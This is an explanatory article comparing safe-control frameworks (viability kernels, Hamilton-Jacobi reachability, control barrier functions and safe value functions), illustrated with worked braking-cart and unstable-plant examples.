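# Safe value functions, viability kernels, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and control barrier functions compared

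## Background: systems that must never enter a failure state

Safe control is the branch of control theory for systems with unacceptable states, such as a car that has hit a wall, an aircraft that has hit the ground, or a walking robot that has fallen over. The controller may have other goals, such as saving fuel or arriving on time, but it must never let the system enter one of those states. This requirement has no time limit, so a controller that only delays a crash has still failed.

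*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a system has to act while the aircraft is still well clear of the ground, because pulling up uses height, and much of the theory is about working out how early it must act.

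Four frameworks make the requirement precise. Viability theory describes the set of all states from which some choice of control avoids failure forever. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns each state the smallest margin, such as distance to failure, that the system will meet from there under the best possible control. Control barrier functions impose an inequality at each state that stops a chosen function from falling below zero. Massiani, Heim and colleagues introduced safe value functions in *Safe Value Functions* (2021). These start from an ordinary task objective and subtract a penalty for failure, large enough that every optimal controller avoids failure wherever it can and still does the task as well as safety permits.

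### States, controls and failure

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future control inputs, determines what happens next. A robot's state might include its position, heading and velocity. The *control input* u is what the controller chooses at each moment, such as acceleration or steering rate, within the limits of the motors and brakes. The *dynamics* are the rule x' = f(x, u), where x' is the rate of change of the state x. In discrete time, the rule gives the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). A starting state and a choice of inputs produce a *trajectory*, the path of the state over time.

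One can fix the inputs in advance as a signal, a function of time, or choose them with a *feedback controller*, a function that takes the current state and returns an input. Machine-learning researchers usually call a feedback controller a "policy", and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also uses that word.

The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter, and the *constraint set* contains all other states. Failure is usually called *absorbing* because it ends the run. Massiani and colleagues model this by moving the system to a sink state, which it cannot leave, as soon as it fails.

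### Two test systems

Two small systems will serve as examples throughout, because both are simple enough to solve by hand.

The *braking cart* has distance x to a wall and velocity v, which is negative when the cart approaches the wall. Its dynamics are

x' = v,  v' = u,  |u| ≤ 1,

and it fails on crossing x = 0. Control engineers call this a double integrator, and it is a stock example in the field. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses almost exactly this version, with a robot in place of the cart.

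The *unstable plant* ("plant" is the engineer's word for the thing under control) has a single number as its state:

x' = x + u,  |u| ≤ 1.

The system fails at |x| = 2. Without control, it stays at x = 0 if it starts exactly there, but any deviation grows, and larger deviations grow faster, like the lean of a stick balanced on a fingertip. The control can cancel a drift of size at most 1.

Neither system has a disturbance, which is an input, such as wind, that the controller does not choose. Numbers marked "direct calculation" follow from the equations above and do not come from a published paper.

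Papers differ on whether the boundary between the two sets belongs to the failure set or to the constraint set. A set is *closed* if it contains its whole boundary and *open* if it contains none of it. Massiani and colleagues take the failure set as closed, so touching the boundary counts as failure. Derajić takes it as open, and so do *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) and *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023). An open failure set is technically convenient because one can write it as the set of states where some continuous function is negative, as Oh and colleagues do. Derajić adds a practical reason. In that work, the distance to an obstacle already includes a buffer, so at a distance of zero the robot has no margin left but is not yet touching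 anything.

The cart follows the open convention (x = 0 is still allowed) and the plant follows the closed one (|x| = 2 is already failure). Switching conventions changes very little. A cart that starts at x = 2 with v = −2 and brakes at full force stops after 2 time units at exactly x = 0, which is safe under the open convention and a failure under the closed one. If it starts at x = 2.001 with the same velocity, it is safe under both. For the plant, only the points x = 2 and x = −2 switch between safe and failure.

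### Why avoiding failure at the next step is not enough

Checking each action in advance, and forbidding it if it would land the system in the failure set, is not enough to keep the system safe. Massiani and colleagues point out that this constraint may become impossible to satisfy later, because nothing can prevent failure from some states that have not failed yet.

In this example, the cart starts at x = 3 with v = −2, and its task is to hold that speed. Every 0.1 time units, a safety check computes where the cart will be one step later and lets it coast unless that position is beyond the wall. The cart passes this check fifteen times in a row and reaches the wall at x = 0, still moving at speed 2. Even full braking over the next step takes it to x = −0.195. To stop in time, the cart had to start braking fully by x = 2, one time unit earlier, because stopping from speed |v| takes a distance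 of v²/2, which here is 2.

A finer time step would not have helped, because the check does not reach far enough ahead. Hobbs and colleagues give a starker example of the same problem, in which a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything. The problem also occurs in simulation. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) reports that an object under acceleration control hit a wall from starting positions of 2 m and 5 m, even though a safety controller was running. According to the paper, an object can start at a "safe" position and still be approaching too fast for the controller's guarantee to hold.

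Checking further ahead helps with the cart up to a point. A cart with approach speed |v| either stops or crosses the wall within |v| time units of full braking, so a look-ahead of that length is enough, but no fixed length covers every speed. Looking ahead works less well for the unstable plant. Above x = 1 its drift exceeds the strongest available control, so x rises whatever the controller does, but it may rise very slowly at first. Under the best control, u = −1, a start at x = 1 + ε leads to failure after ln(1/ε) time units (direct calculation). From 1.1 that is 2.3 time units, from 1.001 it is 6.9, and from 1.000001 it is 13.8. For any fixed look-ahead, some states therefore pass the check although failure from them is certain. Model predictive control plans a finite stretch ahead, applies the first input of the plan and then plans again. Derajić points out that a longer horizon requires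 more computation, and that a finite horizon alone does not certify safety for all future times.

### Forward invariance and control invariance

The solution is to look for a set of states that contains no failure states and in which the system can stay forever. A system that starts in this set and stays there never fails, so the controller does not have to predict the whole future at each step.

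A set is *forward invariant* under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define a system with its controller already plugged in as safe with respect to a set if that set is forward invariant. Hobbs and colleagues stress that forward invariance has no meaning until someone has specified the controller. A set is *control invariant* if from each of its states some control keeps the trajectory in the set for all time. This property depends on the set, the dynamics and the input limits, but not on a particular controller, because it requires only that a suitable control exists.

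In the unstable plant, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is forward invariant under the feedback controller u = −2x, because the dynamics become x' = −x and every trajectory shrinks towards zero. It is not forward invariant under u = 0, because a trajectory starting at x = 0.5 leaves the interval at once and reaches x = 2 after about 1.39 time units. The interval is control invariant in both cases, since control invariance requires only that a suitable controller exists. The interval from −1.5 to 1.5 is not control invariant, although every state in it belongs to the constraint set, because at x = 1.5 even the strongest control leaves x' = 0.5.

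Constraint sets usually have the same defect. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) demonstrates it on a double integrator. With the system right at the position limit and still moving towards the forbidden side, a limited input cannot keep it from crossing. For the cart that would be x = 0 with v = −1. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) puts it more generally: when the inputs are bounded, the set that a constraint defines is unlikely to be control invariant. So one has to find a smaller set inside the constraint set, and a good deal of the work in all four frameworks goes into finding it or describing it. (Readers of the literature should watch the phrase "safe set", which some authors use for any set they want to make invariant and others only for sets that they have shown to be so.)

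Definitions of control invariance also vary. Choi and colleagues require a control signal for each starting state, which may differ from state to state, whereas Hobbs and colleagues require a single control law that makes the whole set forward invariant. In each of the two test systems, one simple rule keeps the system safe from every state where safety is possible. For the cart, the rule is to brake fully while v < 0 and otherwise set u = 0. For the plant, the rule is to set u = −2x, limited to the range [−1, 1].

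The mathematics of invariance predates all four frameworks. According to Ames and colleagues, Nagumo gave necessary and sufficient conditions in the 1940s for a set to be invariant under a system without inputs, and viability theory later extended the idea to systems with a controller.

### Value functions and discounting

Two of the frameworks use *value functions*, which assign to each state the best score that any controller can achieve from there. The designer chooses how to score a trajectory. In reinforcement learning, where a controller improves by trial and error, the score is usually a sum of rewards over time. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead scores a trajectory by its worst moment.

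For the sum, Massiani and colleagues use

G(x, u) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t/τ) r dt,

where r is the reward at time t and u is now the whole controller. The value at x is the supremum of G over all controllers, that is, the maximum, or the limit that controllers can approach if none attains it. The factor e^(−t/τ) is the *discount*. It makes later rewards count for less, and the time scale τ sets how quickly: a reward that arrives after τ time units has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. In discrete time the same discount multiplies the weight by γ = e^(−1/τ) at each step, so that τ = 10 steps corresponds to γ ≈ 0.905.

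Suppose the unstable plant receives a reward of 1 per time unit until it fails, with τ = 10. The value at x = 0 is 10, because the plant can stay there forever. At x = 1.5 the value is 0.67, because even the best controller can delay failure for only 0.69 time units.

People use discounting partly because it keeps the total finite when the rewards are bounded, but it also makes a distant failure count for less. With τ = 2, a penalty of 100 for a crash ten time units away lowers the score by 100·e^(−5), or about 0.67. With τ = 10, the same crash lowers it by 36.8. A controller that maximizes a discounted score may therefore accept a serious crash if it is far enough in the future, so the penalty must be large enough to offset the discounting.

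### Lipschitz continuity

Many of the theorems assume that the dynamics or a value function is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that there is a constant L such that moving the argument by some distance changes the result by at most L times that distance. A Lipschitz function can have kinks, but no jumps or infinitely steep slopes. For example, |x| is Lipschitz with L = 1, although it has no derivative at zero.

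When applied to the dynamics, the assumption guarantees that a starting state and a control signal determine one trajectory, which is why Choi and colleagues adopt it. Without it, more than one trajectory may be possible. The textbook example is x' = √x, where the slope of √x is infinite at zero. Starting from x = 0, the state can stay at zero forever or grow as t²/4, and both satisfy the equation.

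Both test systems are Lipschitz with L = 1, so two trajectories under the same control signal separate no faster than e^t. This causes the long delays in the plant. Under u = −1, a trajectory that starts at x = 1 stays there, and the gap between it and one that starts at x = 1.001 takes 6.9 time units to grow from 0.001 to 1. Lipschitz dynamics thus allow failures that are certain but take arbitrarily long to occur, which is a difficulty for safe value functions.

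### Two meanings of "recovery"

The literature uses "recover" in two unrelated senses, sometimes within the same subfield. When Massiani and colleagues write that thresholding a value function recovers the viability kernel, they mean that the kernel is the set of states whose value is high enough. Recovering the kernel in this sense does not change the system's state. A plainer name for this is *identifying the safe set*.

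The other sense, *returning to the safe set*, is physical. Ames and colleagues observe that noise and modeling errors may push a system out of the set its controller was meant to keep it in, and that suitable controllers will then drive it back. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) treats systems that start outside the set or run into an undetected unsafe region, and requires them to reach the set by a chosen time.

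A system can leave a safe set without failing, and whether it can return depends on which set it has left. If the unstable plant is supposed to stay between −0.5 and 0.5 and a shock moves it to x = 0.8, full control brings it back to 0.5 in about 0.92 time units. If the shock moves it to x = 1.2, no control can bring it back, and by direct calculation it fails within 1.61 time units.

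## The viability kernel: safety as a set of states

Viability theory takes a system's dynamics and a constraint set and identifies the starting states from which the system can stay in the constraint set forever. These states do not depend on the choice of reward, margin function or controller. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, date the field to 1976 and trace its motivation to economics and biology, where a firm or an organism must keep within certain limits without necessarily maximizing anything. They call their method an "inverse approach", in which one first fixes the property that the trajectories should have and then looks for the starting states that allow it, instead of simulating the system from many starting states to see what happens.

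The theory describes a controlled system by the set F(x) of possible rates of change at each state x. This set contains f(x, u) for every allowed input u. For example, if the cart moves at v = −2, its position changes at rate −2 whatever the controller does, but its velocity can change at any rate from −1 to 1. The dynamics are the *differential inclusion* x' ∈ F(x), which requires the state's rate of change to lie in F(x) but doesn't specify how the controller chooses it.

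### The largest control invariant set

The *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which some control keeps the system in the constraint set for all time. A state outside the kernel is *unviable*.

The kernel is control invariant. If x is in the kernel, there is a safe trajectory from x. From any later state on that trajectory, the rest of the trajectory is also safe, so that state is in the kernel too. The kernel is also the largest control invariant subset of the constraint set. In any other such subset, each state has a control that keeps the system in the subset and therefore in the constraint set, so each state belongs to the kernel by definition. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) points out that any control invariant set found inside the constraint set can therefore be used as a safe underestimate of the kernel.

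A system can leave the viability kernel, and Massiani and colleagues note that it then fails within finite time. It cannot enter the kernel from outside without having failed first, because any state from which it can reach the kernel without failing is itself viable and so already in the kernel. If the system can enter a control invariant set from outside without failing, that set is therefore not the whole kernel. For example, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is control invariant for the unstable plant, but the plant can enter it from 0.8, so the kernel must be larger.

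### The kernels of the two test systems

The cart's constraint set is x ≥ 0. If v ≥ 0, the cart is not approaching the wall, and u = 0 keeps it safe forever. If v < 0, full braking stops it over a distance of v²/2, so it is safe whenever x ≥ v²/2. No other control can do better. Since u ≤ 1, the velocity after t time units is at most v + t, and the position is at most x + vt + t²/2. At t = |v| this bound equals x − v²/2. If that number is negative, the cart has crossed the wall by then under every control. The kernel is therefore

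x ≥ v²/2 when v < 0, and x ≥ 0 when v ≥ 0.

If |x| ≤ 1, the input u = −x holds the plant in place. If x > 1, then x' ≥ x − 1 > 0 under every control, so the gap x − 1 grows at least as fast as e^t and the plant reaches 2. Likewise, the plant reaches −2 from any x < −1. The kernel is therefore [−1, 1], half the length of the constraint set. Moving the failure threshold from 2 to 10 would delay failures but not enlarge the kernel. Doubling the control limit would make the entire constraint set viable (direct calculation).

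The kernel also depends on which control signals are allowed. In *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems*, Turriff and Broucke (2009) compute exact kernels for low-dimensional systems. One example is a cart with an added drag term that vanishes at u = 1. If the controller must pick either u = 1 or u = −1 and hold it until the cart stops, the safe states with v < 0 are again those with x ≥ v²/2. However, they show that the one-way condition fails at the boundary point x = 1, v = −√2. Drag there makes u = −1 slow the cart at a rate of about 3.24, compared with 1 for u = 1. A cart just outside the set there can therefore enter it with u = −1 and then switch to u = 1 (direct calculation), so the kernel is larger when the controller may switch.

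### Nagumo's theorem and the tangent cone

Checking control invariance from the definition requires following trajectories forever. Nagumo's theorem lets us check the velocities on the boundary of the set instead.

Imagine standing at a point of the set and drawing arrows in every direction. An arrow belongs to the *tangent cone* at that point if a short step along it lands in the set, or misses the set by a distance that is negligible compared with the step. In the interior, every arrow qualifies. On a smooth stretch of boundary, half of them do, namely those that point inward or run along the boundary. At a right-angled corner in the plane, only a quarter do. Formally, z is in the tangent cone T_S(x) if

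lim inf dist(x + τz, S)/τ = 0 as τ shrinks to 0,

where dist is the distance to the set S.

By Nagumo's theorem, a closed set is forward invariant for a system without inputs exactly when the velocity at every boundary point lies in the tangent cone. In the controlled version, which Choi and colleagues also use, a closed set is control invariant exactly when every boundary point has at least one input u with f(x, u) in the tangent cone. The version in *Viability Theory* also requires the available velocities at each state to form a convex set. Both test systems meet this condition because their available velocities fill a line segment.

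*Viability and Capturability* (Aubin, 2011), a chapter of the same book, explains the condition by considering a short time step h, over which the system moves from x to roughly x + h·f(x, u). The system stays in S if that point is in S, and as h shrinks to zero, this becomes the requirement that f(x, u) lie in the tangent cone.

For the plant, the interval [−1.5, 1.5] fails this test because the tangent cone at x = 1.5 contains only zero and negative velocities, while every velocity available to the plant there is positive. The interval [−1, 1] just passes, because the input u = −1 gives velocity 0 at x = 1. For the cart, the quantity x − v²/2 is zero on the curved part of the kernel's boundary and changes at rate v(1 − u). Since v is negative there, the cart must brake fully (u = 1) to keep this quantity from falling.

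### The regulation map

The *regulation map* gives, for each state in the kernel, the inputs that keep the state viable. In continuous time, these are the inputs for which f(x, u) lies in the tangent cone of the kernel. In the interior of the plant's kernel, every input from −1 to 1 qualifies. At x = 1 only u = −1 qualifies, and at x = −1 only u = 1 does.

In discrete time the map is simpler, since an input qualifies if the next state is in the kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, represents this information as a set of state-action pairs that preserve viability. Aubin proves that any discrete-time controller that always picks its inputs from the map keeps the system in the kernel forever, and that no larger map has this property.

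Aubin also warns that the guarantee can fail in continuous time. The cart provides a simple example (direct calculation). When it stands at the wall, with x = 0 and v = 0, its velocity in the plane of x and v is (0, u), which runs along the kernel's boundary. Every input therefore passes the tangent cone test, including u = −1, full acceleration towards the wall. But if the controller holds u = −1 for any time, however short, the cart crosses the wall. The theorem guarantees that at least one safe trajectory exists and that every safe trajectory uses inputs from the map, but not that every choice from the map is safe.

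The discrete map is also more useful in practice because real controllers hold each input for a short time. Suppose the plant is at x = 0.95 and the controller can change its input only every 0.1 time units. The continuous map allows every input there, but holding u = 1 for one step takes the plant to 1.155, and failure is then certain. The discrete map allows only inputs from −1 to about −0.47 (direct calculation).

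### Saint-Pierre's algorithm

Few systems are simple enough to solve by hand. Patrick Saint-Pierre's *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994) gives an algorithm that computes the kernel by elimination. It starts with every state in the constraint set and deletes those with no possible next state in the set. It then repeats the test on the states that remain, because some of them may have lost their last possible next state. When a pass deletes nothing, the remaining states are the kernel.

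A coarse version of the cart has positions 0 to 6 and velocities 0 to −3. At each step the position changes by v, and the controller then changes v by −1, 0 or 1, keeping it between 0 and −3. The table gives the pass in which the algorithm deletes each of the 28 states (direct calculation). A dash means the state survives.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 | x = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
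| v = 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| v = −1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| v = −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| v = −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – |

The first pass removes the six states whose next position is beyond the wall. The state x = 2, v = −2 survives that pass because its next position is 0. The second pass removes it because it would reach 0 still moving towards the wall, and the first pass removed every state at 0 with such a velocity. That leaves x = 5, v = −3 with no remaining state to move to, so the third pass removes it. The fourth pass removes nothing, which leaves 18 states.

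After n passes, the remaining states are those that can avoid failure for n steps. The process must end on a finite grid, and the result is exact for the discrete system, but it may never end on a continuous range of states. For the plant, the states that can avoid failure for a time t are those with |x| < 1 + e^(−t). As t grows, this set shrinks towards [−1, 1] but never reaches it (direct calculation).

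### Errors from the grid

For the discrete cart, the algorithm deleted the states (x = 2, v = −2) and (x = 5, v = −3), but the real cart can stop from both. They differ because the discrete rule updates the position using the old velocity, so braking takes effect one step late. With a time step h, the required distance is v²/2 + h|v|/2, which at v = −2 is 3 for h = 1 and 2.1 for h = 0.1.

This error happens to be on the safe side. An equally natural rule updates the velocity first, then moves the cart at that new velocity. It requires a distance of only v²/2 − h|v|/2, so with h = 1, a cart at x = 1 with v = −2 counts as safe, but the real cart would crash from there (direct calculation).

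Both errors vanish as h shrinks. Saint-Pierre proved that the computed sets converge to the true kernel as the time step and grid spacing go to zero together in a suitable way. *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case* (Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1993) proves convergence under a weaker condition than Lipschitz continuity. These results cover proper discretizations, not every discrete-time model that looks similar. In Aubin's example, the whole interval [0, 1] is viable under the logistic equation x' = rx(1 − x), but under the map x_{n+1} = rx_n(1 − x_n) with r > 4, the kernel of the same interval is a Cantor set, an infinite set of points that contains no interval.

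In most systems the next state also falls between grid points. Saint-Pierre enlarges the set of successors by a small ball so that it always contains a grid point, but this gives the controller options it does not really have. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) explains that the computed set then generally includes some unviable states, though fewer on a finer grid. For the plant, enlarging the available velocities by 0.2 in each direction is equivalent to raising the control limit to 1.2. The computed kernel becomes [−1.2, 1.2], which includes unviable states such as x = 1.2 (direct calculation).

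A grid computation can therefore, with no visible sign of error, certify states as safe when failure from them is inevitable. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, stress that the kernel computed on a finite grid may be neither an overestimate nor an underestimate of the true one. Their method gives guaranteed bounds at any resolution for discrete-time systems. It simulates one step from the center of each grid cell and uses the Lipschitz constant to bound where the rest of the cell could end up. One bound identifies cells that are certainly safe. If the controller has finitely many inputs, a second bound identifies cells from which failure is certain. The algorithm then splits the undecided cells and tries again.

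### Disturbances and the discriminating kernel

When a disturbance acts on the system, the controller must keep the system in the constraint set whatever the disturbance does. The *discriminating kernel* is the set of states from which it can do so, provided that it can observe the disturbance's current action before choosing its own. Computing this kernel requires solving a game, and *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) gave early algorithms for such games.

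If the plant has a disturbance d of size at most 0.2, so that x' = x + u + d, the kernel shrinks to [−0.8, 0.8]. If the same disturbance acts on the cart's acceleration, the guaranteed braking rate is only 0.8, and stopping from v = −2 takes a distance of up to 2.5 instead of 2 (direct calculation).

In these two cases it doesn't matter whether the control or the disturbance is chosen first, because full control against the push is the best response to every disturbance. In other systems the order matters. Suppose the disturbance can reverse the plant's control, so that x' = x + d·u with d equal to 1 or −1. If the controller sees d before choosing u, it can correct for the reversal and keep the full kernel [−1, 1]. If it must choose u first, any nonzero control may act in the wrong direction, and the kernel shrinks to the single point 0 (direct calculation). Choi and colleagues assume the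 controller chooses first, so their boundary condition requires one input that works against every disturbance. This is the more cautious choice for safety, since few real controllers can measure a gust of wind before responding to it.

The discriminating kernel can also handle grid errors. In *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, Liniger and Lygeros (2017) treat the rounding error as a disturbance that works against the controller, whereas Saint-Pierre's enlargement in effect lets the error help the controller. For the plant with an error of 0.2, this replaces the unsafe estimate [−1.2, 1.2] with the safe estimate [−0.8, 0.8]. Their guarantee covers every state in the cell around a viable grid point, which matters because a real car's state is almost never exactly on a grid point. They tested the method on miniature race cars, whose planner considers only trajectories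 that stay in the computed kernel. Their simulations and experiments suggest that the more cautious kernel makes the driving safer and the laps slightly slower.

### The cost of computing the kernel

All of these grid methods need much more memory and computing time as the number of state variables grows. With 100 grid points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 points, a four-variable system needs 100 million, and a six-variable system needs a trillion. Aubin says the methods become difficult in practice above four or five dimensions, and storing the regulation map takes extra dimensions for the inputs. Liniger and Lygeros's full car model has six state variables, so they planned with a simplified four-variable model.

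Grid methods still face this limit. Tabbara and colleagues tested their guaranteed bounds on systems with up to five dimensions. Several papers from 2026 try to avoid computing the whole grid, or to divide up the work. *Towards safe and optimal flight* (2026) computes only the boundary of a conservative kernel for a multirotor drone by solving optimal control problems. Each solution is a trajectory that passes through further boundary states, so one solution yields many points. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) starts from a candidate safe set that is nearly right and updates only some of the states at each iteration. If the process converges and the environment does not change in the meantime, the result is the viability kernel of the initial candidate set. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026)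 handles dynamics that combine a conventional model with a neural network correction. It bounds the kernel from inside and outside with unions of intervals, using algorithms that can run in parallel.

### What the kernel leaves open

The viability kernel, even when computed exactly, only classifies each state as viable or unviable. For the plant, x = 0 and x = 1 are both viable, but at x = 1 the controller must apply full control forever, and any outward push makes failure certain. Similarly, x = 1.001 and x = 1.9 are both unviable, but the controller can delay failure for much longer from x = 1.001. Ranking the states requires an additional function, such as the HJ value.

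The kernel also does not determine which controller to use. In most of its interior, the regulation map allows every input, so a further rule has to choose among them. That rule could optimize a task objective, but Aubin and colleagues also consider rules that do not optimize anything over the future. One such rule, *heavy* control, keeps the input constant for as long as viability permits. Under this rule, the cart that starts at x = 3 with v = −2 and u = 0 would coast to x = 2, the last point at which it can safely start braking, and brake there.

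## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability: safety as the worst margin along the best trajectory

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability replaces the viability kernel's yes or no with a number, the smallest safety margin along the system's trajectory under the best control and the worst disturbance. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe this as turning a "game of kind", which the controller either wins or loses, into a "game of degree", which has a score. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, call the viability approach direct and this one indirect, because it first solves an optimal control problem and then obtains the safe set from the value function. The extra step is worthwhile because the value function solves a differential equation for which good numerical methods exist.

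### The game between control and disturbance

A margin function g(x) is negative exactly in the failure set. For the cart, the position x will do. In general one can use the distance to the failure set, counted as negative inside it. A trajectory's score over a horizon T is the lowest margin along it. The controller tries to raise this score, and the analysis assumes that the disturbance lowers it as far as possible. The *HJ value* is

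V(x, T) = min over ξ, max over u, of min_{0≤s≤T} g(x(s)).

Here u is a control signal and ξ is a *strategy* for the disturbance, a rule that assigns a disturbance signal to every control signal. The strategy must be *nonanticipative*, meaning that if two control signals agree up to some time, the disturbance's responses must also agree up to that time. The disturbance can therefore depend on past and present control inputs but not future ones.

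The disturbance has the advantage even though the minimum over ξ comes first in the formula, because ξ is a rule for responding to the control, not a fixed signal. The discriminating kernel uses the opposite convention. Real wind does not respond to a controller, but Bansal and colleagues explain that for any control one chooses, some possible disturbance is the worst, and the guarantee has to cover it.

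Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, considered other rules for what each side knows. If both sides had to fix their whole signals in advance, the game would not describe a feedback controller. If the disturbance knew the controller's future inputs, it would have more information than any real disturbance. Letting both sides react only to the current state would be more realistic, but it would be harder to derive a differential equation. Nonanticipative strategies give the disturbance slightly more information than it would have under state feedback, so the resulting safe set may be too small but never too large. According to the CMU Intent Lab, the difference disappears when the dynamics are separable, with control and disturbance in separate terms.

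The same method handles unknown parameters, such as the mass of a load, by treating them as disturbances. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this can be too pessimistic, because it lets a constant but unknown parameter change from moment to moment.

### Backward reachable tubes

The *backward reachable tube* of the failure set contains every state from which the disturbance can force a failure within the horizon T, whatever the controller does. The states outside the tube make up the finite-horizon viability kernel. Bansal and colleagues distinguish the tube from the backward reachable *set*, which contains the states from which the disturbance can force the system to be in the failure set at exactly time T.

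The cart example shows why safety requires the tube. Starting from x = 1.5 and v = −2 under full braking, the cart passes through the wall after 1 time unit, reaches x = −0.5 after 2, and comes back out after 3. After 4 time units it is at x = 1.5 again, so checking only its position at time 4 would wrongly classify the starting state as safe (direct calculation).

Mitchell and colleagues close this loophole by giving the disturbance one more input, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the dynamics. By setting it to 0, the disturbance can freeze the system in the state with the lowest margin until time T, so the final margin equals the lowest margin along the trajectory. They mention that Lygeros published a completely different proof in 2004 for systems without a disturbance. In software, the freeze takes a single line of code. The graphics-processor solver in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi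 Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) computes a new value at each time step and keeps the smaller of the old and new values.

### The dynamic programming principle

Suppose first that there is no disturbance, and split the horizon at a time h. The lowest margin over the whole horizon is the smaller of two numbers, the lowest margin before h and the lowest margin after it. What happens after h depends only on the state x(h) and on the later inputs, and the best achievable result from there is V(x(h), T − h). Therefore

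V(x, T) = max over u of min{ min_{0≤s≤h} g(x(s)), V(x(h), T − h) }.

This is the *dynamic programming principle*, which a solver can use to build the value for a long horizon from values for shorter ones. With a disturbance, the same equation holds with a minimum over nonanticipative strategies in front.

### The variational inequality

Letting h shrink to zero turns the principle into a differential equation. Over a short time h, the value along the trajectory changes from V(x, T) to approximately

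V(x, T) + h·(∇V·f − ∂V/∂T),

where ∇V is the list of slopes of V in each state variable, and ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes because the state moves.

The value cannot exceed the present margin, because the minimum over the trajectory includes the present moment, so g − V ≥ 0. By the dynamic programming principle, the value also cannot exceed what the best control achieves from the next state, so the quantity in brackets is at least zero under the best control. If V is strictly below g, the worst moment is still ahead. The first short stretch of the trajectory then does not affect the minimum, so V(x, T) equals the best value at the next state and the quantity in brackets is exactly zero.

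A single equation expresses all of this, here with the disturbance included:

0 = min{ g − V, max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d) − ∂V/∂T },  with V(x, 0) = g(x).

It requires both terms to be nonnegative and at least one to be zero, a condition called a *variational inequality*. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, write it in this form, except that they count time backwards from the end of the horizon.

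The *margin term*, g − V, caps the value at the present margin and is zero where the worst moment is now. The *rate term*, the remaining expression, makes the present value reflect later danger. Where the rate term is zero, the value stays constant along the best trajectory. With the rate term alone, V would depend only on the state at time T, giving the backward reachable set instead of the tube.

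### The value of the braking cart

With margin x and no time limit, the cart's value is

V = x − v²/2 when v < 0, and V = x when v ≥ 0.

An approaching cart comes closest to the wall at the point where full braking stops it. A cart that is stationary or moving away is already at its closest point. The value is 1 at x = 3, v = −2, and −0.5 at x = 1.5, v = −2.

The formula satisfies the variational inequality, where ∂V/∂T = 0 because there is no time limit. For v < 0, ∂V/∂x = 1 and ∂V/∂v = −v, so ∇V·f = v − vu = v(1 − u), which reaches its maximum of 0 at u = 1. For v ≥ 0, the margin term is zero and ∇V·f = v ≥ 0 (direct calculation).

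States with V ≥ 0 are exactly those in the viability kernel, and the value also shows how much room is left. The earlier disturbance of up to 0.2 on the cart's acceleration lowers the value at x = 3, v = −2 from 1 to 0.5. A value of −0.5 means that the cart would end up 0.5 beyond the wall if the wall did not stop it, because the HJ calculation lets trajectories continue after a failure instead of treating failure as absorbing.

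### Viscosity solutions

The cart's value function has a slope everywhere, but many value functions have kinks where ∇V does not exist, even when the margin function and dynamics are smooth. Ignoring the kinks would allow false solutions.

Suppose a boat moves along a line with a post at x = 0. Its velocity is x' = u + d, where the engine controls u, with |u| ≤ 1, and the current determines d, with |d| ≤ 2. The margin is the boat's distance from the post, |x|. The current can overpower the engine and carry the boat towards the post at a net speed of 1. The value is therefore |x| − T when T ≤ |x| and 0 when T is larger.

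The function W = |x| − T, taken for all T, satisfies the variational inequality wherever x is not 0, because its rate term is −1 + 1 = 0 and its margin term is T. But at x = 0 and T = 1 it equals −1, and a distance cannot be negative. The variational inequality fails to exclude W only because it does not apply at x = 0, where W has a kink.

A *viscosity solution* must also pass a test at its kinks, using smooth functions that touch it there. The right-hand side of the variational inequality, computed with the touching function's derivatives, must be at least zero if that function touches from above and at most zero if it touches from below. W fails this test at x = 0, where the function −T touches it from below. The margin term there is T and the rate term is 0 + 1 = 1, so the smaller of the two is positive. The true value passes everywhere (direct calculation). The lecture notes by Bressan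 (2011), *Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations and Optimal Control Problems*, introduce one-sided differentials, the sets of slopes that such touching functions can have.

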